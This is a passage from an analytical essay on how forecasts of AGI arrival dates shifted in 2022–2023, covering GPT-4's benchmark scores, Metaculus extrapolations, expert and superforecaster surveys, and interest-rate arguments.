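GPT-4 improved most on MMLU. A version of PaLM with extra training had set the previous record of 75.2%, and GPT-4 closed three quarters of the gap between that score and 90%. OpenAI published only the average across the 57 subjects, so the report didn't show whether GPT-4 fell below the 75% minimum in any of them.

GPT-4 was much better at programming than GPT-3.5 but still far from the standard. On LeetCode, a website where people practise for programming interviews, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. That was a third of the total, compared with an eighth for GPT-3.5. On Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, GPT-4 ranked below the 5th percentile. The GPT-4 report does not mention APPS. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of proposed forecasting questions from after GPT-4's release, includes one on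 whether progress will stall before the best score on APPS's interview-level problems reaches 30%. This implies that no system had reached 30%, while the stronger question requires 90%.

#### Had GPT-4 memorised the answers?

*Long list of AI questions* also warns that OpenAI may not have taken enough care to keep test questions, or close variants, out of the training data. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) argues that GPT-4 had crammed for the well-known American exams without learning to reason. It cites other researchers' results on less familiar exams. GPT-4 did very badly in every subject except English on China's college entrance exam, and it solved close to 20% of the mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes.

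Those exams are also harder than the SAT, so the low scores don't show that the SAT result was false. OpenAI's own figures are also uneven. GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, an American school mathematics contest, which was lower than GPT-3.5's score. It scored 60 on the AMC 12, which is meant for older pupils. For Metaculus forecasters, the objection matters mainly for the SAT test, which limits practice exams to exclude cramming. It has less force against a 16-point rise on MMLU over a model from the same laboratory, unless OpenAI's newer data contained far more of the test.

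### How large a revision the tests justified

A system must pass all four tests of a question, which limits how much good news about the easy ones can do. Write E for passing the two written tests of the weaker question (Winogrande and the SAT) by some date, and H for passing the Turing test and learning the game by then. The chance of passing everything is

P(all four) = P(H) × P(E, given H).

Suppose GPT-4 made it certain that an AI would pass the written tests but gave forecasters no evidence about the others. Then P(E, given H) rises to 1, P(H) stays the same, and the chance of passing everything is divided by the old value of P(E, given H).

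A forecaster in October 2022 with a median of 2028, who assumed the same chance of arrival every year, would have put a little under 30% on weakly general AI by mid-2025. By late March 2023 the figure was about 50%, some 1.7 times as high. For the written tests alone to explain this rise, the old P(E, given H) must have been below 60%. The forecaster would have had to see more than a 40% chance that a machine able to pass for human and teach itself Montezuma's Revenge would fail at school mathematics or ambiguous pronouns. Few people can have believed this, especially as PaLM had already scored 85.1% on the pronouns.

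On the stronger question, the median fell from 2040 to about 2033. If the probability was still spread at just under 2 percentage points per year, as the April 2022 quartiles implied, the chance of general AI by 2033 rose from about 37% to 50%, a factor of nearly 1.4. GPT-4 had come close to passing one of the required tests, MMLU. By the same argument, this could explain the whole rise only if forecasters had previously seen more than a one-in-four chance that a machine able to assemble a model Ferrari, write interview-standard programs and withstand two hours of hostile questioning would fail a multiple-choice test.

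Most of the revision must therefore have rested on what forecasters inferred from GPT-4 about the tests it had not taken. There was some evidence for such inferences. A model that writes better answers is more likely to pass a Turing test, and GPT-4 combined images and language in one network, which the "unified" clause requires. Progress was also faster than people had expected. In 2021, professional forecasters had predicted a score of 63% on MMLU by June 2023, which was 23 points too low.

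OpenAI's work on predicting its own results may be the most informative part. Its researchers trained much smaller models in the same way as GPT-4 and fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is the amount of computation, L is the model's remaining error at predicting the next token, and c is the error that no amount of computation removes. Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, and without using any partial results from it, they predicted its final error accurately from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. The researchers also predicted in advance how often GPT-4 would solve most of the problems in a set of short programming tasks, using models with at most a thousandth of the computation. These predictions were good except for the easiest group of problems, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. A laboratory that can do this can plan further increases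 in scale with less risk of wasting its money, and an outsider who learns of it has reason to expect the increases to continue.

However, OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and total computation secret, so outsiders could not work out what the next step would cost. This evidence also had little to do with robots. It supports a moderately earlier date on the stronger question and, for anyone who thought a laboratory would beat the game if it tried, a larger change on the weaker one. Even odds by mid-2025 are hard to justify on this evidence, because one of the four tests was untouched and the model could not learn from experience.

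People in the forum discussions also confused the arrival of weak AGI with the question's tests for it. Jonathan Yan asked under Leong's post why anybody was still forecasting weak AGI, since Microsoft's researchers had already claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Erich Grunewald replied by pasting in the question's four criteria. David Mathers added that the benchmarks don't matter in themselves, and that people presume passing them goes together with the abilities that would transform an economy.

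### What ChatGPT told people who knew GPT-3.5

Developers could use GPT-3.5 models before ChatGPT was released, and on the published tests those models were about level with PaLM, which Google had announced in April 2022. GPT-3.5 scored 70.0% on MMLU, compared with PaLM's 69%, and was three and a half points behind PaLM on Winogrande. OpenAI turns such a model into a chatbot by training it further on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after this step and found that the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams. If the same held for GPT-3.5, a forecaster who already knew the series learned almost nothing about the written tests from ChatGPT.

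In the LessWrong discussion of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, one commenter described a criticism they kept seeing, that people who update should update all the way. According to this criticism, people who had used GPT-3 in 2020 could see where the technology was heading, so everyone should have expected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and their release should have changed nobody's mind. The commenter replied that most people had not been in that position. Before the public could try these systems, reports of imminent AGI sounded as breathless as cryptocurrency scams. Only direct use could show outsiders the difference between GPT-4, which works, and IBM's Watson, which in the commenter's view did not, so the news had reached them only a few months earlier.

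The reply is sound as a matter of probability. A company praises its product whether or not the product works, so its praise is weak evidence. If a sceptic thinks that one in five much-praised AI systems does what its makers claim, another enthusiastic article leaves her estimate at 20%. If she then spends an hour running tests that a working system passes nine times in ten and a useless one passes once in ten, a pass raises her estimate to 69%. Samotsvety (2023), a group of experienced forecasters, gave similar reasons when it revised its own AI forecast in January 2023. Its members had spent a lot of time with the latest systems and had watched other people build applications on them, and Microsoft was negotiating to invest billions more in OpenAI. They counted all this as further information.

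It is a weaker defence of Metaculus's forecasters than of the general public. Google and DeepMind had published scores on Winogrande and MMLU, so a forecaster who had read the tests did not have to rely on anyone's tone of voice. An evening with ChatGPT also gave no evidence about whether AI could play an Atari game or control a robot arm. If the fall came from outsiders discovering in 2023 what close observers had known since 2020, many of those outsiders were probably also new to the question. In that case, each had good reason to forecast an early date, but the community's date fell because their forecasts replaced older ones in the weighting. Well-informed people who treated the new date as fresh evidence would have been counting facts they already knew a second time.

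### Extrapolating the forecasts

*When will a human level AI be built?* (2022), a magazine article published by Return in the autumn before ChatGPT's release, predicted general AI by 2025 using a method its author called "looking at Metaculus trends and squinting". Metaculus's forecast for what the article calls digital-only general AI was then 2028 and had been getting earlier. If that trend continued, the forecast date would match the current date in 2025. The author admitted that it is foolish to expect a trend to continue in a straight line, but he thought Metaculus's users knew less about AI than he did and were therefore too cautious.

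The LessWrong user who plotted the stronger question's median extrapolated it using code by Rylan Schaeffer. A line through all the data fell by 5.5 years per year, which implied that the forecast date would equal the current date on 9 October 2025. An earlier download of the same data had given 6.5 years per year and a crossing in June 2025. A line through only the forecasts from 2022 onwards fell by 16 years per year and gave a crossing on 31 October 2023.

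Both days passed without general AI. At the beginning of 2024 the stronger question's date was still eight years off. On 30 October 2025 Metaculus was still taking forecasts on the weaker question, with a median almost a year ahead, and in 2026 Metaculus listed both questions as open. (A committee could in principle still decide that some earlier system had qualified, since the questions resolve to the date on which its makers first described it.)

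The crossing date depends on two numbers. If the forecast date falls by s years per year, and the calendar moves forward by one, the gap between them closes at s + 1 years per year:

time to crossing = present gap ÷ (s + 1).

The steep line gives a gap of 10.2 years on 24 March 2023, which matches the actual forecast. Closing at 17 years per year, that gap would disappear in about seven months. The gentler line gives a gap of 16.5 years for the same day, more than six years above the actual forecast, because the rise of 2021 had distorted the line. If the forecast date fell by 5.5 years per year from the true gap of about ten years, the crossing would come in October 2024, a year earlier than on the plot.

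The slope in turn depends on where the line starts. Joining the March 2023 forecast to each of three earlier readings on the stronger question gives:

| Starting point | Slope, in years per year | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2022, at 2045 | −13 | December 2023 |
| July 2022, at June 2036 | −5 | around the end of 2024 |
| September 2022, at July 2043 | −20 | September 2023 |

Starting the line in September 2022 instead of July makes its predicted date for general AI more than a year earlier. A line through the weaker question's forecasts in 2021, when they rose from 2032 to 2047, would never have reached the present, because the forecast date was getting later much faster than time was passing. One commenter said that the choice of model can decide the conclusion in advance.

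A deeper problem is that extending the line uses the forecasters' past revisions as evidence about the future but rejects the forecast those revisions led to. In March 2023 the community put even odds on general AI by about 2033. Extending the line to Halloween 2023 implies that these forecasters were wrong by ten years, that they would all discover it within seven months, and that they would be right on the day they did. The plot gives no reason for any of these claims. The Return article gives one for the first, its author's belief that other forecasters know too little.

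### When the turn came

Gwern saw an inverted V in the plot and wanted to fit two straight lines to it, joined at a corner. By eye, he put the corner in December 2021, which puzzled him because he remembered nothing pivotal from that month. If the turn had come in or after February 2022, he could have pointed to Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2 or Gato.

Another user proposed chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. People were starting to notice it at about that time, though examples had circulated on Twitter earlier. The same user thought the forecasts were too noisy to pick out a month, since some made in early 2022 gave later dates than some made in late 2021. In a third reading, there was no corner. The date had risen slowly, dropped steeply in one step in early 2022, and then stayed fairly flat or drifted down with a lot of noise.

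The step best fits the other evidence. Recorded dates on the weaker question went from 2047 in October 2021 to 2043 in early April 2022, and then to 2032 in under three weeks. For the stronger question, the steep line gives about 2053 at the start of 2022. According to Hadshar, one team in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament that year wrote that Metaculus's date for AGI was 2042 and had dropped by 15 years in recent months. That implies a date of about 2057 before the drop, the same year The Decoder gave for July 2022. The date may well have reached the mid-2050s early in 2022, shortly before the April reading of 2045.

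When two joined lines are fitted to the forecasts, a sudden drop in spring 2022 can also produce a corner in December 2021. The lines can't drop suddenly, so the second has to start falling early to pass through the middle of the drop. DeepMind's language model Gopher and OpenAI's image generator GLIDE did appear that December and may have started a slow decline, but explaining the rest doesn't require a forgotten breakthrough.

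The answer also determines whether the slope of 16 years per year described a trend that could be extended. It did if the date fell steadily from December 2021. But if most of the fall took place in a few weeks of spring and a few months around GPT-4, the slope was an average of two drops and the uneven plateau between them, and it could not predict a third drop.

### Alarm, hype or a coin toss

Yudkowsky had long maintained that there would be no fire alarm for AGI. Leong suggested that the March forecasts might be it. Greg Colbourn replied that the alarm had first gone off inside DeepMind in 2017, or OpenAI in 2020, and was now deafening. Someone on LessWrong pointed out that most governments had never heard of Metaculus, and suggested a better candidate, an April 2023 YouGov poll in which 46% of American adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Others argued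 over whether a warning that nobody heeds counts as an alarm. One said that an alarm only has to send the signal, while another said that the comparison had always been about the effect on people. The Metaculus date failed the second standard, since those who followed it were mostly worried already.

In the most popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called titotal countered with a forecast of no AGI within ten years. Titotal expected a bubble like the dot-com boom, which would deflate when people found that deep learning does badly where data are scarce or where mistakes do serious harm, as with self-driving cars. People would keep using AI for the things it is good at. Titotal thought that AGI, if it came at all, was decades away and needed conceptual breakthroughs, far more computing power, or both.

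In November 2025 another user, Yarrow Bouchard, wrote that it was too early to judge the bubble but that the prediction looked good. That is fair, but it is weak evidence against Metaculus. A forecaster with a ten-year median and a constant yearly chance would have given general AI only a 17% chance of arriving by then. Its absence therefore favours titotal's certainty that it would not arrive over that forecast by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.83, or 1.2.

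Guy Raveh downvoted Leong's post because he thought Metaculus's forecasts on this subject were no more reliable than chance. Gabriel Mukobi asked what chance meant here, since spreading the probability evenly over all future years would obviously be worse. Vasco Grilo supposed that Raveh meant the site's record on resolved AI questions, where the community's forecasts from more than six months ahead had done no better than a constant 50%. A day later, Raveh explained that the forecasts gave no more information than flipping a coin to decide whether AGI would come in one period or another, and that he could think of no default distribution to compare them with.

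Raveh's comparison to a coin flip is exactly right for whether general AI will arrive before or after the median date, because a median gives each an even chance. The useful information is the date itself. If 2033 were no better than chance, 2023 or 2150 would have been just as good a forecast, and Raveh probably did not believe that. Mukobi himself regarded the forecasts only as rough averages of what informed people think, useful for following how opinion in that community changes but no substitute for working out one's own view.

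Outside the forums, writers tended to leave out the qualifications. The Decoder's headline announced "human-like AI by 2026", which was the weaker question's date, although the article described the tests accurately. The article also said that about a year earlier the weaker question's date had been October 2042 and the stronger one's mid-2057, but both dates were from before the fall of spring 2022. This implied that the stronger question's date had moved 25 years in one year, whereas readings made at the time showed a change of about five years since July 2022.

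ARK Invest used the data to argue that AI was advancing faster than forecasters anticipated. Its chart shows the expected wait for general AI falling from 80 years, before GPT-3, to 50, 34, 18 and finally 8, and marks product launches along the way. No one entered the 80-year figure as a forecast on the stronger question, which opened three months after OpenAI described GPT-3. According to a note under the chart, ARK derived part of the series from the weaker question. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so the drop from 18 years to 8 looks almost as large as the drop from 80 to 34.

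In a presentation for investors, ARK drew two projections from the last point, one assuming that the forecast is now "well-tuned" and the other that the forecast error continues. In the first, the wait shortens by a year each year and general AI arrives in about 2032. The second repeats the LessWrong user's extrapolation and assumes that every past revision corrected a mistake in the same direction.

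## 2022 and 2023: whether other forecasters moved too

The papers on PaLM and Gato were public by the spring of 2022, and ChatGPT was released that November. If those systems justified the revisions on Metaculus, forecasters elsewhere should have made similar revisions at about the same time. Some did, but machine-learning researchers, the largest group whose answers can be dated, hardly changed their forecasts until after ChatGPT's release.

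### Machine-learning researchers

Since 2016 AI Impacts, a research organisation, has asked researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences when they expect "high-level machine intelligence". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) defined this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption, and estimate when such machines would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted them. A smaller group answers a similar question about when machines could do every occupation.

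Each respondent gives three points on a curve, such as the years by which she sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each respondent's points, average the curves with equal weights, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) kept almost all the questions unchanged. The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), widened the survey pool from two publication venues to six. The Hungarian business site Portfolio gives the results of a further round from December 2024 in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

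| Answers collected | Responses | Every task, 50% chance by | Every occupation, 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*AI Impacts first published the 2022 date for every task as 2059 and later recalculated it.*

AI Impacts accepted answers to its 2022 survey from 12 June to 3 August, after Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato had all appeared. Metaculus's date for the weaker question had just moved from 2043 to about 2027. The surveyed researchers' date for AI that could do every task was within two years of the date in the 2016 survey, and their date for AI that could do every occupation was 26 years later than in 2016. AI Impacts described the timeline as about eight years shorter because the wait had dropped from 45 years to 37, but six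 of those eight years were the time that had passed between the surveys.

Two surveys six years apart could miss a rise and fall in between, like the one on Metaculus from 2020 to April 2022. A separate survey offers weak evidence of one among the researchers. In late 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), in which they also re-surveyed some of the 2016 respondents. That panel's date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the panel was small and the change was not statistically significant. The full 2019 sample gave 2060, for a slightly easier milestone.

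Many respondents may also have had no settled view to revise. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests that they gave whatever number of years sounded reasonable for a hard problem. In 2022 they expected a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker by 2027, although the three judges he relied on agreed that a program had reached that standard in 2019. People who missed the poker result may have missed PaLM too, so their unchanged date is weaker evidence against the April revisions than it seems.

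#### Thirteen years in one

By October 2023 the date in Grace and colleagues' survey had fallen from 2060 to 2047. This is better evidence that people changed their minds than anything on Metaculus from the same months. Metaculus forecasters choose when to visit, see the crowd's median, and get more weight if their forecasts are recent. Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone on a list of published authors whose address they could find, so enthusiasts could not join in large numbers after a product launch. They described the topic vaguely and offered $50 or an equivalent donation. Respondents didn't see one another's answers, and each counted equally.

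The respondents were still mostly different people each time, and only about 45 of those who answered in 2022 had taken part before. The wider pool in 2023 could also have shifted the date, but those who had published at the original two conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's. Only 15% of those contacted responded, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about it. Such a bias would make the date too early in both years, but would explain the fall only if it had grown between them.

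The date itself is much less reliable than the change in it. Half of the respondents were asked for the years in which they expected given probabilities, and the other half for the probabilities in given years. The two wordings ought to produce the same answer. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported a wait of 29 years (to 2051) from people asked for years and 46 years (to 2068) from people asked for probabilities. In 2023 the waits were 17 years (to 2040) and 34 years (to 2057). Both dates moved 11 years earlier, which is less than the 17-year gap between the wordings. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) adds that fitting and combining the curves requires several judgement calls.

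Near-term expectations moved far less. The researchers also forecast 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, and the dates for these came only one year earlier on average. For 11 of the 32, the date moved later. Some contrast is to be expected, because the probability curve is flat around a distant median, so a given change in probability moves the date by more years. In 2022 the combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. If the probability between those years is spread evenly, the chance by 2047 was 33%. A year later it was 50%, which doubled the odds from about 1:2 to 1:1.

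ChatGPT, GPT-4, rival chatbots and two widely signed public letters about AI's dangers all came between the two surveys, and nobody can tell from the answers how much each mattered. The timing still supports Metaculus's second fall but not its first. After ChatGPT, Metaculus's date for the stronger question fell from 2040 to about 2032, and the researchers' date fell by somewhat more. In the spring of 2022, when Metaculus's forecasters cut more than a decade from the weaker question, machine-learning researchers showed no comparable change. The researchers' date did not rebound after 2023. It was 2042 in December 2024, which counts against the idea that they had briefly overreacted to a chatbot.

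### Superforecasters who knew about the fall

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months and closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts on AI and other catastrophic risks. They first forecast alone, then argued in teams and revised their forecasts. Because the answers to long-run questions will not be known for decades, the institute used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers.

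Its question about "advanced AI" is unusually close to the two on Metaculus. It has mostly the same tests as the stronger question, but the AI must learn Montezuma's Revenge instead of building the model Ferrari. Hadshar ranks it between the two Metaculus questions in difficulty.

The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. If they had agreed with Metaculus, it would have been between 2028 and 2040, the dates on the site's easier and harder questions that day, so they were 20 years later than the harder question. The experts' median was 2046, as was that of the nine AI specialists among them. Everyone had access to the spring's papers, and at least one team had discussed the 15-year drop on Metaculus. Some teams listed other forecasters' recent moves to earlier dates as an argument for an early date, and the superforecasters had heard this argument before they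 settled on their forecasts.

This is the most serious reason to doubt that the first fall was a response to clear evidence, but it has limits. Only 32 to 34 superforecasters answered, and they had earned that title by forecasting political and economic questions that resolved within about a year. Hadshar also gives no median from before the spring, so the superforecasters' dates may have started even later and fallen a long way.

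Their other answers were hard to reconcile. Between November 2022 and February 2023 the institute asked the participants for the chance of AGI by 2070, now defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that transforms the economy as profoundly. The superforecasters' median was 13%. In the same survey, they gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. The later deadline can't be less likely. (These are medians over the same 78 people, who may each have been roughly consistent, but the result suggests that few had thought hard about either number.)

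#### Samotsvety

Samotsvety, the forecasting group discussed above, expected AGI much earlier than the tournament's superforecasters did. In September 2022 it put 32% on AGI within twenty years. On 21 January 2023 its members gave 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. These January forecasts were for a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% by ability who had experts to help. A straight line between the 2030 and 2050 figures gives about 50% by 2043.

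The forecast chance of AGI within twenty years had gone from 32% to about 50% in four months, so the odds had slightly more than doubled, about the same change as in the AI Impacts survey. The period included the release of ChatGPT but not of GPT-4. Samotsvety's members were skilled forecasters who had spent much more time on AI than most of the tournament's forecasters had. The two groups' dates alone don't show whether this knowledge made them better judges or whether people who already expected AI soon chose to spend their time on it.

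### Two researchers explain themselves

Ajeya Cotra revised her forecast before ChatGPT. In 2020, while working for the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, she had published a model of when it would become affordable to train "transformative AI", meaning software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. The model uses an estimate of the human brain's computing power to estimate how much computation it would take to train a network of similar ability. It then projects how fast computation will get cheaper and how much more a company or government will be willing to spend. The forecast is the first year in which the training run would cost no more than that amount.

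A hypothetical example shows how sensitive the forecast date is to the model's inputs. Suppose the training run would cost a trillion dollars today and the largest budget is a billion. If the price halves and the budget doubles every two and a half years, the thousandfold gap shrinks by a factor of four each time and closes in about 12 and a half years. If computation is half as expensive as the modeller thought, the date comes only 15 months earlier. If the brain estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000, the wait doubles.

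In August 2022 Cotra announced that her median had moved to 2040, from 2052 according to Alexander or 2050 according to Hadshar. By Alexander's count, she gave four reasons, of which about one and a half were that GPT models were more impressive than she had expected. Another was that she had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative. The rest were corrections to her forecasting model, including one for overestimating the cost of computing in 2020.

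By the summer of 2022, one close observer had brought her forecast forward by ten or twelve years, much as Metaculus had. But her revision covers two years, from the autumn after GPT-3 to the summer after Gato, and only part of it was a response to new systems. She had also lowered the bar, which brings the date forward even if expectations about AI haven't changed.

Matthew Barnett, who had offered in April to bet against short timelines, shortened his own in December. In *Updating my AI timelines*, he put his median for transformative AI at about 2047 and the single most likely time at about 2035. He dated its arrival to the first year in which world output grows by more than 30%, or something equally significant happens. He gave no earlier median, but described the change as substantial.

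Barnett's main reason was that he had expected language models to struggle with long chains of reasoning, where one mistake ruins the rest, but using them, including ChatGPT, had convinced him otherwise. He added that this reflected his own earlier ignorance rather than any major new ability in GPT-3.5. When a commenter asked what role ChatGPT had played, he replied that he had tried GPT-3 before but had never been good at writing prompts for it, so its replies were often incoherent. ChatGPT changed his mind more than almost any other language model had. Barnett followed the field closely enough to build forecasting models of it, so his case weakens the objection that informed people could have learned nothing from a chatbot running on a known series of models. Another commenter, whose median was already between 2032 and 2042, became more worried about the danger after the same experience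 but did not change his date.

Barnett had other reasons. A model he built had produced a median of 2037. He had underestimated the gains from larger training runs and how quickly companies might spend $10 billion or more on one. He had also given more thought to AI speeding up AI research. He now expected regulation to delay transformative AI by three to ten years, rather than the twenty he had once imagined. Of these reasons, only the one about spending may have depended on events in 2022.

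### Which dates can be compared

Barnett and the AI researchers both gave 2047, but for different events. Barnett was forecasting when the world economy would have been transformed, including any delays from laws or catastrophes, while the researchers were forecasting when the machines would be feasible, assuming no major disruption to science. Barnett said that without coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes or a basic error in his thinking, he would weakly bet on a date before 2039.

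High-level machine intelligence, as worded, is far more demanding than either Metaculus question, since "every task" includes plumbing and surgery. Forecasters disagreed about how many years this adds. Alexander points out that Metaculus's users expected only one to five years between a system that passed the tests and one that beat humans at everything. If they were right, the difference in definitions accounts for at most five years of the gap between about 2032 on the stronger question and 2047 in the researchers' survey. The tournament's superforecasters expected this step to take much longer. They thought a system would more likely than not pass the "advanced AI" tests by 2060, but put the chance of AI that could replace human labour by 2070 at only 13%.

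Comparing each group's forecasts with its own earlier ones avoids most of this difficulty, if the group kept the same definition. AI Impacts kept its definition but Cotra changed hers, so some of the ten or twelve years by which her forecast moved should be subtracted before comparing that shift with Metaculus's.

### Whether the groups were independent

Several groups moving the same way is strong evidence only if they reached their views separately. One reason Barnett gave for his revision was that almost everyone else was moving to earlier dates, except those who already expected AI within about 15 years. He said he had allowed for a "bandwagon effect", but not by how much. Teams in the tournament cited Cotra's report and the forecasts of Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation that had commissioned the report. Cotra and Barnett published on LessWrong, which many of Metaculus's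 AI forecasters read.

For forecasts that are equally accurate and whose errors have the same correlation r with one another, the average of n is as informative as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7. No one has measured the correlation among these groups, but it is unlikely to be small for people who cite each other.

Forecasters can also revise their dates at the same time even if they aren't copying each other and the news isn't what changes their minds. Daniel Kokotajlo, in a comment that Alexander quotes, observed that striking events prompt people to return to the question and think through the arguments again. He returned to it himself in April and May 2022, after almost two years without forecasting on it. He already expected AI soon, and his date changed mostly because he built models. He is another existing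 Metaculus user who changed his mind that spring, but PaLM and Gato seem to have affected when he did so more than what he concluded.

The AI Impacts respondents are the least exposed to this problem, because they number in the thousands, come from many countries and mostly work on narrow technical subjects. But they had all seen ChatGPT. Their agreement with Metaculus in 2023 therefore shows that two largely separate groups reacted similarly to the same evidence, and both could have overreacted.

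### Interest rates

Bond investors are an even more separate group, and they have a lot of money at stake. In January 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* that these investors did not expect transformative AI within about thirty years. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect what is publicly known. Halperin was the commenter who had asked in April whether the fall in Metaculus's dates came from new forecasters.

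Their argument uses a standard equation for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + γg.

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth at 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone expects growth of 30%, it is 31%, because hardly anyone wants to save for a future in which they will be rich. Expecting AI to kill everyone has a similar effect. People have no reason to save for a year they won't live to see, so the yearly chance of extinction adds to ρ. In both cases, people save less and borrow more, which raises interest rates.

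Even a moderate chance should noticeably raise long-term interest rates. When the essay came out, long American inflation-protected bonds yielded roughly 1.5% a year after inflation. At that rate, an inflation-adjusted dollar to be paid in thirty years costs 64 cents today. If investors came to see a 50% chance that by then they would be either dead or too rich to care about the money, the payment would matter to them in only half of the possible futures. They would pay 32 cents for it, and the yield would rise to 3.9%, far above actual long-term rates after inflation.

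The main reply is that prices reflect the best-informed opinion only if the people who hold it can profit by trading, and here they mostly can't. Someone who bets on extinction cannot collect, someone who bets on a boom may have to hold the position for decades, and people who expect AI soon have very little money compared with the bond market. Chow and his co-authors had anticipated this. They argued that an investor doesn't have to wait for the AI, because the bet pays as soon as other investors change their minds and rates rise, and that a person who expects doom can borrow now and spend the money. That works if opinion shifts well before the event. If most investors ignore the subject until the last few years, betting early means losing money for a long time, which few professionals can afford. Low rates are therefore good evidence that the typical investor did not expect transformative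 AI, but much weaker evidence that the typical investor had considered it.

Long-term real interest rates don't help date the change of opinion. They rose from below zero to about 1.5% in 2022, the year Metaculus's forecast dates first fell, but central banks were raising rates to fight inflation, which is enough to explain the rise without any news about AI.

The bond market and the Metaculus forecasters could also both have been right, because a system might pass the stronger question's tests without changing economic growth much. The tournament's superforecasters expected something like this, giving a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060 and about a 3% chance of growth above 15% in any year before 2100.

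## How accurate forecasts of AI progress had been

Nobody can yet score the forecasts on the two date questions, because neither has resolved. But Metaculus and other sites have asked hundreds of shorter-range questions about AI, and many of those have resolved. Moving the date earlier in 2022 and 2023 corrected a known error if forecasters had usually expected progress later than it came, but made an old error worse if they had usually expected it too soon.

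Most of the studies use one of two scores. The Brier score is for yes-or-no questions. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The log score is for questions about quantities. It is the logarithm of a ratio, the forecast probability curve's height at the true value divided by a flat curve's height. Higher is better, and a flat curve scores 0.

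### Sixty-four answers by July 2021

In July 2021, while the forecast date for the weaker question was still getting later, the forecaster Charles Dillon reviewed all 259 AI questions on Metaculus and found 64 resolved ones he could use. For each, he took the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through the question's life, before the answer became obvious.

Forty-one of the questions asked whether some development would happen by a deadline. The forecasts implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. If the questions had been independent and the probabilities accurate, 11 or fewer would have happened only 2.5% of the time. But one slow year can delay many developments at once, so the true figure is higher.

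The crowd's Brier score on these questions was 0.203, which is better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. But a person who gave every question the same probability, anywhere between about 19% and 34%, would have done at least as well as the crowd. Nobody knew beforehand that 27% of the developments would happen, but it would have taken little insight to guess that most would miss their deadlines.

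On 16 questions with numerical answers, progress was faster than forecast eight times and slower eight times. The forecasters were overconfident, however. Only two of the true values fell in the middle half of the forecast distribution, where about eight should have. Independent, well-calibrated forecasts would do that badly about once in 500 attempts.

The remaining seven questions were about when events would happen, and six of those events came earlier than forecast. That result is misleading because, when most questions in a set concern distant dates, the ones that have already resolved will mostly be early arrivals. Dillon therefore also looked at the date questions that were still open. The crowd had given 11 of the 41 date questions at least a 25% chance of resolving by the time of the analysis, which implied that about six would have resolved, and four had.

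Dillon found weak evidence that forecasters expected AI progress too soon. All of his yes-or-no questions had run for less than a year, half of them for 77 days or less, and some forecasts failed for trivial reasons, such as nobody attempting a benchmark or a team not submitting its result to a journal. His result is therefore of little use for judging forecasts of general AI. Still, anyone who had used it to adjust the date questions, months before the spring of 2022, would have moved the forecast dates later.

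### Two benchmarks that outran the forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley whose group had made the MATH benchmark, opened a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy. Entrants forecast the best score on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with $5,000 in prizes per benchmark. DeepMind later compared Chinchilla's MMLU score with the contest's forecasts. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported how the first year had gone.

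| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising pictures altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters had assigned very low probabilities to scores as extreme as the actual results on MATH and MMLU.

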